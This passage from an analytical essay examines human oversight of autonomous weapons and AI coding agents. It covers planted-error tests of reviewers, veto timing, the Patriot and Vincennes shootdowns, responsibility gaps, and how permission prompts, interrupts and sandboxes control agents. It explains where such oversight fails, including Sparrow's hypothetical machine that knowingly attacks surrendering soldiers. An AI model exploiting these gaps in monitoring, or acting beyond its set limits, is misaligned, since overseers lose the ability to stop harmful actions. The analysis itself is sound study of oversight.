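| Good software, careful reviewers | 100 | 80 | 99.2% | 20 |
| Good software, careless reviewers | 100 | 20 | 99.8% | 80 |
| Bad software, careless reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 98.0% | 800 |
| Good software, reviewers who reject 1% at random | 100 | 1 | 99.0% | 99 |

The approval rate is lowest in the case with by far the most mistakes. Reviewers who reject proposals at random look slightly stricter than careful reviewers but catch almost no mistakes. A high approval rate may mean that reviewers aren't paying attention, or that the software rarely proposes anything they should reject.

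A better test is to slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. An army could plant false targets among the real ones and block them from reaching a weapon. With a hundred planted errors, it could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The errors would have to resemble real mistakes, such as a clinic with an out-of-date military label. They would also have to be rare enough that reviewers didn't start looking out for them, since people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

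Repeating the test at 20, 100 and 500 proposals a shift would do much to settle the dispute. If reviewers caught about the same share of errors at 500 as at 20, the critics would be wrong about volume, at least for that task. If the share fell sharply somewhere in between, the army would know how many proposals its reviewers can handle, and could slow the software down or hire more reviewers. The army should also record how many correct proposals reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

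Published rejection rates would help if they included the reasons for each rejection and the results of tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors. Armies would also need to examine a random sample of approved strikes afterwards, including ones nobody has complained about. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

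The US military doesn't seem ready to publish figures like these. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. But according to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, a spokesperson has since said the military can't tell which strikes relied on machine learning.

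## Whether a supervisor can step in at machine speed

A supervisor on the loop has to stop only the few actions that are wrong, so software can act thousands of times a day without waiting for approval. This seems to avoid overloading reviewers, but the supervisor has to stop each wrong action before it does harm, which is hard when the machine acts within seconds.

### The condition for a useful veto

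A veto can work only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the effect cannot be undone

The time available to step in starts when the machine begins the wrong action. Transmission takes up part of that time, because the picture has to reach the supervisor and the command has to travel back. The deadline can come after launch. A Patriot crew, for example, can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on that air defence system on and off for more than 35 years.

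Suppose an attack drone picks the wrong truck and starts a 20-second dive. In the last three seconds it is too close to turn away, so the supervisor has 17 seconds to step in.

| Step | Seconds with a good radio link | Seconds with a delayed link |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor | 1 | 3 |
| The supervisor notices the dive | 4 | 4 |
| The supervisor sees that the truck is the wrong one | 6 | 6 |
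| The supervisor decides to stop the attack | 3 | 3 |
| The command reaches the drone | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 19 |

At the supervisor's average speed, the veto arrives in time over the good link but too late over the delayed one. Two extra seconds of delay each way add four seconds in total, because both the picture and the command arrive late. Even over the good link, the veto will sometimes fail, because a supervisor who takes 15 seconds on average will sometimes take more than 17. An army therefore needs to know how often the veto arrives in time, not just the supervisor's average time.

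A slower weapon gives a supervisor much more time to step in. An uncrewed patrol boat might alert its supervisor when it selects a suspicious vessel, then have to follow the vessel for 20 minutes before it can fire. The supervisor might take one minute to notice the alert, five to check shipping records and two to consult a superior. That leaves 12 minutes, so a few seconds of radio delay hardly matter. The supervisor could make the same checks and still veto the attack if they noticed the alert within about 13 minutes.

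Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions. That is plausible for the diving drone and for a ship's gun whose operator may have three seconds, but it is too broad a claim for the patrol boat. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) makes a similar argument, but its example of good human judgement is a slow case. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had, by the Council's account, 30 minutes to decide that a warning of nuclear attack was a false alarm.

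### Why people who only watch are slow

Long periods of watching a machine work correctly make supervisors slower to notice and understand a problem, so they need more time to step in.

Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s is the classic experiment on noticing, and it grew out of concern about radar operators who missed submarines. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

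The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from this research, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. "Cannot" seems too strong for Mackworth's results, which show only a partial decline. But his volunteers had something to detect every few minutes, whereas the supervisor of a reliable weapon might wait months for its first serious mistake.

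Bainbridge was writing mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes, where engineers had automated the routine work and left operators to handle whatever went wrong. This produces several ironies:

- Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.
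- Operators lose skills they don't practise. They then have to take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.
- The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in.

A veto is particularly hard to use well at speed because understanding a situation takes time. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who has to act within seconds can't do that, and may know that a weapon is about to fire without knowing which friendly aircraft are due back or why the radar picture has changed.

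Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of awareness in 1995. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. The researchers then made the system fail. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how well they understood the situation, and those who had understood less took longer to decide on their own.

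This suggests keeping supervisors involved in some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several ways to divide a task between person and computer for that reason. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence on such intermediate levels of automation as limited and somewhat mixed, so an army shouldn't assume that giving supervisors a few manual tasks will keep them alert.

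### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in a way that comes to:

fan-out = time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

If a surveillance drone can fly usefully for five minutes without attention and each interaction takes one minute, the fan-out is 5 ÷ 1 + 1, or six drones. The supervisor can leave one drone (the "plus one") and attend to five others for a minute each before returning to it.

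This works only if the drones need attention one after another. Suppose instead that each drone needs attention for one minute in every six, at random. When one drone needs help, the chance that at least one of the other five needs it too is 1 − (5/6)^5, or about 60%. The chance is higher once a queue forms, because waiting drones still need help. If two drones are each about to attack the wrong target in 30 seconds, a supervisor who spends a minute on the first can't veto the second attack in time.

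Six drones would also keep the supervisor busy for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep this supervisor just below that level, at 67%.

Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits an average of one minute for the supervisor, the fan-out falls to 5 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or 3.5. The supervisor can then handle three drones, half the original estimate.

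They tested the revision on 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including waiting time cut the estimated number of drones a person could handle by 36% in this version, where people had the least routine work, and by up to 67% in the others.

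People's failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of waiting time when the mission required few changes of plan and 72% when it required many. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also didn't measure how many wrong attacks people vetoed. But the experiment is fairly good evidence that a supervisor can overlook a problem even when watching only four drones.

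In an experiment, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also found that the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the supervisor can manage. Better software may therefore not raise the number much until supervisors learn when they can safely leave the robots alone.

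### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

In the first case, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired in what they thought was self-defence.

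The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery didn't have the codes for a second identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

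The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley presents the shootdown as a failure of automatic operation, but in the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew launched the missile. If so, they may have been in the loop in the ordinary sense, approving an attack based on a false label.

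The second case is a clearer failure of supervision. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But its batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

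An Army board found that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. The officer could legally and technically stop the missile, but first had to realise that the order had launched one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It blamed poor friend-or-foe identification, poor information sharing, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 allied flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones.

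### The Vincennes and the limits of both cases

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain approved the attack just under four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

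The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked properly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military signal. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

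| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An aircraft, wrongly labelled as a missile | A missile that didn't exist | A climbing aircraft with a civilian signal |
| What people did | Fired after about a minute | Readied the launchers without meaning to fire | Misread the data and approved the attack |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 290 |

The F/A-18 and Flight 655 incidents are weak evidence for or against supervision. Opponents can cite the F/A-18, where nobody meant to fire, but a Patriot crew with the same false track and training might well have approved the shot if asked. Defenders can cite Flight 655, where human approval led to a far worse disaster. Aegis had recorded the airliner's correct height and signal, but automatic firing by the Vincennes would have spared it only if somebody had written a firing rule that gave those readings enough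 weight.

The cases also don't show how often either kind of control works. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That rate is alarming, but it covers only the occasions when Patriot fired. To judge the crews as supervisors, we would also need to know how many wrong engagements they prevented.

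### Can better design restore the veto?

Defenders of supervision can accept most of this evidence and reply that it comes from badly designed supervision. Better alerts would help people notice problems, slower machines and automatic pauses would give them more time, and training would help them understand what they see. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Bainbridge thought people needed alarms to catch rare faults, and more alarms to catch faults in those alarms, but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse them. An alert can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

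The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an alert, but it was false. An alarm helps a supervisor catch the software's mistakes only if the alarm uses information the software got right or didn't use, such as data from a separate sensor or a list of friendly flights.

**Slower speeds.** Direct experimental evidence supports slowing machines down. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people guide simulated robots through mazes. With one type of robot, people kept an average of 4.44 going at the slowest speed but only 1.62 when the robots moved five times as fast. A slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, and that should also be true in combat, though combat is very different from a maze.

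The Tornado case also supports a delay, since the British board thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. A delay usually matters much less for an attack drone than for a ship's gun, so a sensible default would be to delay attacks and fire quickly only in defence against incoming weapons.

**Automatic pauses.** The machine can be set to stop when it encounters something unusual and stay stopped until a person acts. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She also thought that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

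In the F/A-18 case, putting the launchers on standby served as a pause, but taking them off standby also authorised the system to fire. "Get ready" and "fire" need to be separate commands, and the screen should show plainly what each will do. A pause can also make a weapon useless. After the second shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley considered this too slow to be practical against many ballistic missiles, but luckily no more came.

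Official reviews severely criticised Patriot training. An Army briefing found that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Defense Science Board wanted exercises to include confusing situations and surprises.

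The Army did change its training, and crews began practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the software's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the amount of training hadn't increased substantially, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would look like. He doubted that anyone could reliably supervise such a complex automated system. Training is probably necessary, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much it improved Patriot crews' ability to stop a wrong shot.

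### Tests that could settle the matter

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the shootdowns, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A good test would have to include the boredom, because crews who know that an exercise starts at ten o'clock will be more alert than crews on an ordinary night shift.

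An army could test supervisors, as it could test reviewers, by planting mistakes. It would run a weapon in its normal mode on ordinary shifts, with the launchers disconnected, and occasionally feed it a false target. It would measure the time from the machine's mistake until a stop command took effect, and count how often the stop came before the deadline. It should also count needless stops, and repeat the test with more machines, longer radio delays and several mistakes at once.

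Other crews would face the same false targets in a mode that requires approval. If they let through as many mistakes as the supervisors did, the problem would lie in the information or the training, and moving people from on the loop to in the loop wouldn't fix it. If the supervisors did much worse, critics of on-the-loop control would have evidence that the 2003 shootdowns can't provide. Repeating the test on both groups with slower speeds, pauses or new training would show which remedies work.

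The test would need a lot of shifts. If crews stopped all of 60 planted mistakes in time, the army could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20. Showing with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 planted mistakes without a failure. To keep the mistakes surprising, the army might plant one every ten shifts, so 60 would take 600 shifts. Forty Patriot units, about as many as the United States sent to the 2003 war, could complete those in 15 shifts each.

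Armies would also have to act on the results. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In 2003, the Army went to war with crews it had trained to trust the system.

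## Whether judgement given in advance leaves someone responsible

If people often can't approve or stop a machine's actions in time, more depends on the limits set beforehand. But even if a commander sets those limits carefully, a drone may kill people whom nobody chose to attack. People disagree about whether the commander, or anyone else, can fairly be held responsible for those deaths.

### Sparrow's argument

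The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine doesn't malfunction. It recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to try:

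1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence what such a machine does but don't determine it.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish something that is unable to suffer.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
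6. So armies may not use such weapons.

An army could punish the commander anyway, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair to the commander.

Sparrow argues that when armies kill their enemies, the least they owe them is that someone is responsible. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he argues, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. But he accepts that accidents happen in war. A weapon fails his test only if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes, so one such death in a thousand strikes wouldn't rule it out. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how often such deaths happen.

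The case for excusing the programmers is sound if they warned the army about a weakness, because the army accepted that risk by using the weapon. But programmers are still to blame if they were negligent, as Sparrow agrees.

Excusing the commander is the most doubtful step in Sparrow's argument. Sparrow accepts that commanders remain responsible for existing autonomous weapons, as they do for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks this changes once a machine really chooses its own targets, and he compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes choices but isn't fully responsible for them. The comparison seems to support holding the commander responsible, because people blame the adults who send children into battle. Sparrow could reply that those adults are guilty of using child soldiers, not of each killing the children commit. That distinction is real, but it still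 leaves someone bearing serious responsibility.

Holding the machine itself responsible by punishing it is the least promising option. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea seriously, but Sparrow points out that a machine able to suffer in the way punishment requires would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so an army would gain little by sending it in a soldier's place.

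### Accepting the risk in advance

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that these machines carry out processes rather than make decisions, so a commander who sets a weapon's targets, area and hours is using it as an extension of the commander's own will. Wood's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption.

Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this may use it where there are no bulldozers, but would be wrong to launch it near a building site. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air can't control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and is using it negligently. A commander who launches the weapon carelessly likewise has control but misuses it.

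This is a good answer for any weakness that the commander knows about or should have discovered. It helps less if the weapon also attacks snowploughs and no test has revealed this. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he rules out weapons that learn during a mission, whose weaknesses could change after the commander had studied them.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. There would then always be a named person to hold responsible, and generals might be more careful about which weapons they allow. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make somebody deserve it. A general who accepts responsibility without understanding the weapon would also fail the tracing condition, which requires both.

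### What criminal law covers

Defenders of advance control can reply that command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, already covers delegated force. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, shows why it fits machines badly. The doctrine generally applies when:

- a subordinate has committed a crime, or is about to;
- the commander has effective control over the subordinate;
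- the commander knows about the crime or has reason to know;
- the commander fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

War crimes require intent or recklessness, so a weapon can't commit one, and the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. It is also doubtful that the commander has effective control, because nobody can punish a weapon and it is hard to prevent behaviour that nobody foresaw.

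Courts can still judge the commander's own conduct. A commander who recklessly sends a weapon that can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones into a city could be directly guilty of a war crime. Crootof considers such cases easy. The hard case is when a weapon meant to attack warships sinks a cruise ship, though nobody intended harm or acted recklessly. She argues that no court could convict anyone for that under current law, and that no court should.

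These cases are harder to tell apart when testers have measured a weapon's error rate. A Red Cross commentary that Crootof quotes describes a reckless person as someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Read literally, that definition includes most artillery officers and every commander who launches a drone knowing that it has a 3% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, so a court would presumably have to ask whether the risk was reasonable. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence, that means at least knowing that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so a 3% chance would hardly be enough.

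Ordinary negligence isn't usually enough for a war crime, but according to the same commentary, failing to take necessary precautions can deserve disciplinary punishment. Laura Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks people have overlooked administrative accountability. An army could demote a careless commander without proving a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) is less satisfied with existing law, because neither criminal nor civil law guarantees that individuals will answer for what fully autonomous weapons do. It wants personal accountability because punishment deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned.

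### Foresight and the Harpy

A commander may have full authority to launch a weapon but be unable to foresee what it will hit. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies to an area, circles for hours, and attacks enemy radars that it finds transmitting. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the last human decision is the decision to launch, not a judgement about a particular target. Whoever launches the Harpy knows only that its targets will match a programmed description.

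The manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that current systems had no loitering mode. But its promotional material described a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks autonomously.

The gap between what a commander authorises and what the weapon does grows with the duration of the mission, its area and the variety of targets. Suppose intelligence officers have checked every radar in the area before launch. After that, for each type of radar on the weapon's list, a new one starts transmitting about once every ten hours in each 100 square kilometres, at random. The expected number of unchecked radars is then:

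0.1 × hours × (area in km² ÷ 100) × types of radar

| Mission | Expected unchecked radars | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 100 km², one type | 0.05 | 5% |
| 6 hours, 100 km², one type | 0.6 | 45% |
| 6 hours, 1,000 km², one type | 6 | Over 99% |
| 6 hours, 1,000 km², three types | 18 | Almost certain |

Most of these radars might be lawful targets, but the enemy might have parked one beside a hospital. On the shortest mission, the commander has more or less chosen the targets. On the longest, the commander can foresee that the weapon will find radars nobody has checked, but cannot foresee where they will be or who will be near them.

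Knowing the general risk can be enough for blame. A driver who speeds through a village is responsible for hitting a child, even without knowing which child would be in the road. But a careful driver may be blameless if a child runs out from behind a van. The commander of the six-hour mission is more like the speeding driver, unless there was good reason to think no civilians were near any possible target.

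Wide limits on a mission make surprises more likely, but they also make it easier to blame the commander, because the commander should have expected a surprise. The clearest responsibility gaps would therefore come from rare failures on carefully limited missions.

### The person nearest the machine

When a complex system fails, people may blame someone who had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

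One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning went silent at extreme angles and returned whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem, and replacement of the sensors had begun, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

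In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company the maximum of €225,000. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, and both said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) noted that the judgment contradicted investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Investigators had recovered the flight recorders and published a full report, but almost 17 years after the crash the courts still hadn't settled who was responsible.

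The moral crumple zone is an objection to nominal approval as much as to autonomy. Elish reports that in 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking on a turn signal. The driver would be in the loop for every lane change and easy to blame if one went wrong. An officer who approves a strike on the basis of one cropped photograph is in much the same position. Sparrow raises a similar problem with fighter pilots who rely on AI to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot who fired should take the blame, even though the pilot made the final decision.

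A commander who signs a mission order could become a moral crumple zone too, if engineers knew about a fault and nobody warned the commander.

Elish studied public blame instead of legal liability. The article covers a handful of well-known accidents that Elish chose, so it can't show how often this happens. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the software, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators may therefore be blamed less when investigators finish their work before the public hears the story.

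### Liability, blame and repair

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because "responsible" can mean three things. A person is legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay. A person is morally to blame if they deserve criticism for what they did. A person or institution may also have a duty to explain what happened and repair the damage, even if they did nothing wrong. Helping to cause a strike doesn't by itself make someone criminally liable. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that the law also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

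Human control can secure some of these without the others.

| Arrangement | Criminal liability | Moral blame | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, with time and evidence | The approver, if reckless or worse | The approver, for a bad decision | The approver can give reasons |
| In the loop in name only | Hard to prove against the approver | Mainly whoever designed the process | A name, but few reasons |
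| On the loop, with time to stop the attack | A supervisor who knowingly lets an unlawful attack continue | The supervisor, and whoever switched the weapon on | The supervisor's account and the weapon's records |
| On the loop, without time | Whoever switched the weapon on, if reckless | The same person, or those who set up the arrangement | Mainly the weapon's records |
| Over the loop, with well-informed limits | The commander, if they ignored a serious danger | The commander, for taking an unreasonable risk | The order and the weapon's records |
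| Over the loop, with poorly informed limits | The commander, if they knew they were guessing | The commander, or whoever withheld the information | The order, but perhaps not why it failed |

Informed approval is best at leaving someone responsible, because one person chose the target and can explain why. Informed limits do nearly as well when a strike goes wrong in a way the commander should have expected. If nobody could have expected the failure, informed limits may leave nobody to punish or blame, but an army that kept good records can still explain what happened. None of these arrangements secures compensation for the victims, which depends on whether the state has to pay.

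### Making the state pay

International law already requires a state to make full reparation when its forces break the laws of war, whether or not a court convicts anyone. But Crootof argues that for about seventy years lawyers have concentrated on trials of individuals, and that the institutions for holding states to account have stagnated.

Crootof illustrates the difference with Henry Wirz, a Confederate captain accused in 1865 of mistreating and killing Union prisoners. Wirz said he wasn't to blame for the short rations and overcrowding. If he did his best with what he had, she argues, it was unjust to brand him a war criminal, and the Confederate States should have paid reparations instead. If he enjoyed torturing prisoners, he deserved punishment. Wirz could also have been guilty of his own crimes while the Confederacy was responsible for conditions in the camp.

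Crootof therefore proposes a law of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and modern tort law developed when industrial machines began to injure people whom nobody had meant to hurt. States would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual was at fault. In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) also proposes an international system of liability for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, for which nobody is currently liable.

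State liability addresses the problem of foresight, because an army can foresee errors that its individual commanders can't. Suppose each mission carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal error from a fault that testers couldn't find. Each commander can reasonably expect their own mission to go well, but an army that flies 1,000 missions should expect about one such error. The army also decides how many weapons to buy and how thoroughly to test them. If it had to pay for every error, it would have a reason to test more.

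States would have to agree to this, and Crootof acknowledges that they have shown little interest. She cites research that found states had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few had come into force. A rich state might also treat compensation as a running cost of war, and money wouldn't provide the personal condemnation that Human Rights Watch wants. But in the hard case there is no guilty person to condemn, and Crootof would keep war-crimes trials for people who act wilfully.

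### The seconds before anyone can intervene

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Oktenli argues that a system that acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react has in practice acted without authority, leaving the commander responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made.

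That is right if the army allowed the weapon to act only because a supervisor could stop it. It is too strong if the action fell within limits a commander had set, because the commander made a decision earlier. But Oktenli also points out that a system can take hundreds of small steps a minute that each look permissible but together cause harm. Limits set in advance have this problem too. A commander might allow drones to block roads, jam phones and fire on armoured vehicles, without realising that together these could trap families in the middle of a battle with no way to call for help.

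Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI that would check for authority before any high-stakes action, wait for a fixed time, and cancel the action if the authority didn't arrive. A person would have to approve the most dangerous strikes, which would make someone responsible for each one, at least in name. But requiring approval would have its usual drawbacks when a missile is seconds away or the enemy is jamming the radio. Low-stakes actions could go ahead without a person, so somebody would still have to decide in advance which actions count as low-stakes.

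### What would settle it

Sparrow and Wood disagree partly about what responsibility is, and evidence will not settle that. But it could show how often a wrong strike leaves nobody to blame.

No court seems to have ruled on a commander's guilt for a strike whose target an autonomous weapon selected, so it is unclear how judges would treat a known error rate, or how much a commander must find out about a weapon before launching it.

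Published investigations would show whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake. The British report on the Tornado shot down in 2003 let outsiders judge how much blame the missile crew deserved. They can't do the same for the Minab school strike until the Pentagon releases its findings.

Investigators also need records that link the outcome to an authorisation. These would include the signed order and its limits, the software version and its test results, the warnings the commander received, and what the sensors detected when the weapon selected its target. The Senate's defence bill would require records of target selection, but these wouldn't show what the commander knew.

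Wood would be largely right if most wrong strikes involved an ignored warning or an obvious question that nobody asked, and armies could then discipline the people concerned. If most came from faults that careful testing couldn't have found, there would often be nobody to blame, and the victims' best hope of compensation would be something like Crootof's war torts.

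## How commercial AI agents use the three models

The software that runs an AI agent can save every instruction, action and approval. AI companies have used such records to publish figures on human review. Armies keep comparable figures private, and outsiders rarely see the records of autonomous weapons. Most of the published figures concern coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Leading examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

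### How an agent works through a task

A language model reads the user's request and everything that has happened so far, and proposes one step, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops the process.

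The AI model can act only through the surrounding software, so people put the controls there. A permission prompt holds back a step until the user approves it, which puts the user in the loop. A live view of the agent's progress with an interrupt button puts the user on the loop. Users over the loop rely on limits they set beforehand. They might confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can change only certain files and reach only certain websites. They might also set a list of allowed actions or a spending limit, and audit the agent's records afterwards.

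### One coding task under each model

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers tax twice. The agent takes 40 steps. It reads or searches files 22 times, edits files eight times and runs tests seven times. It also installs a software library, opens a web page and sends the finished change to the shop's shared code repository.

If the agent must ask permission for everything except reading and searching, the owner answers 18 prompts. One or two involve a real choice, such as whether to trust the new library. Most are about another edit or test run.

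With an interrupt button instead, the owner doesn't have to answer any prompts. If the job takes six minutes, each step is on screen for an average of nine seconds. The owner might notice the agent rewriting refund code that already works, and stop it once. Stopping late does little harm if the software keeps old versions of the files, but the owner can't recall an email the agent has already sent to customers.

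An owner over the loop decides at the start which folder the agent may change, which websites it may reach, whether it may touch the live shop, and how long it may run. At the end, the owner reviews the finished change and decides whether to use it. The owner can reuse these limits for the next task.

| Where the owner stands | Before | During | After | For 20 similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
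| In the loop | Nothing | 18 approvals | Nothing | 360 approvals |
| On the loop | Nothing | Six minutes of watching, one interruption | Nothing | Two hours of watching |
| Over the loop | Four limits | Nothing | One review | 24 decisions |

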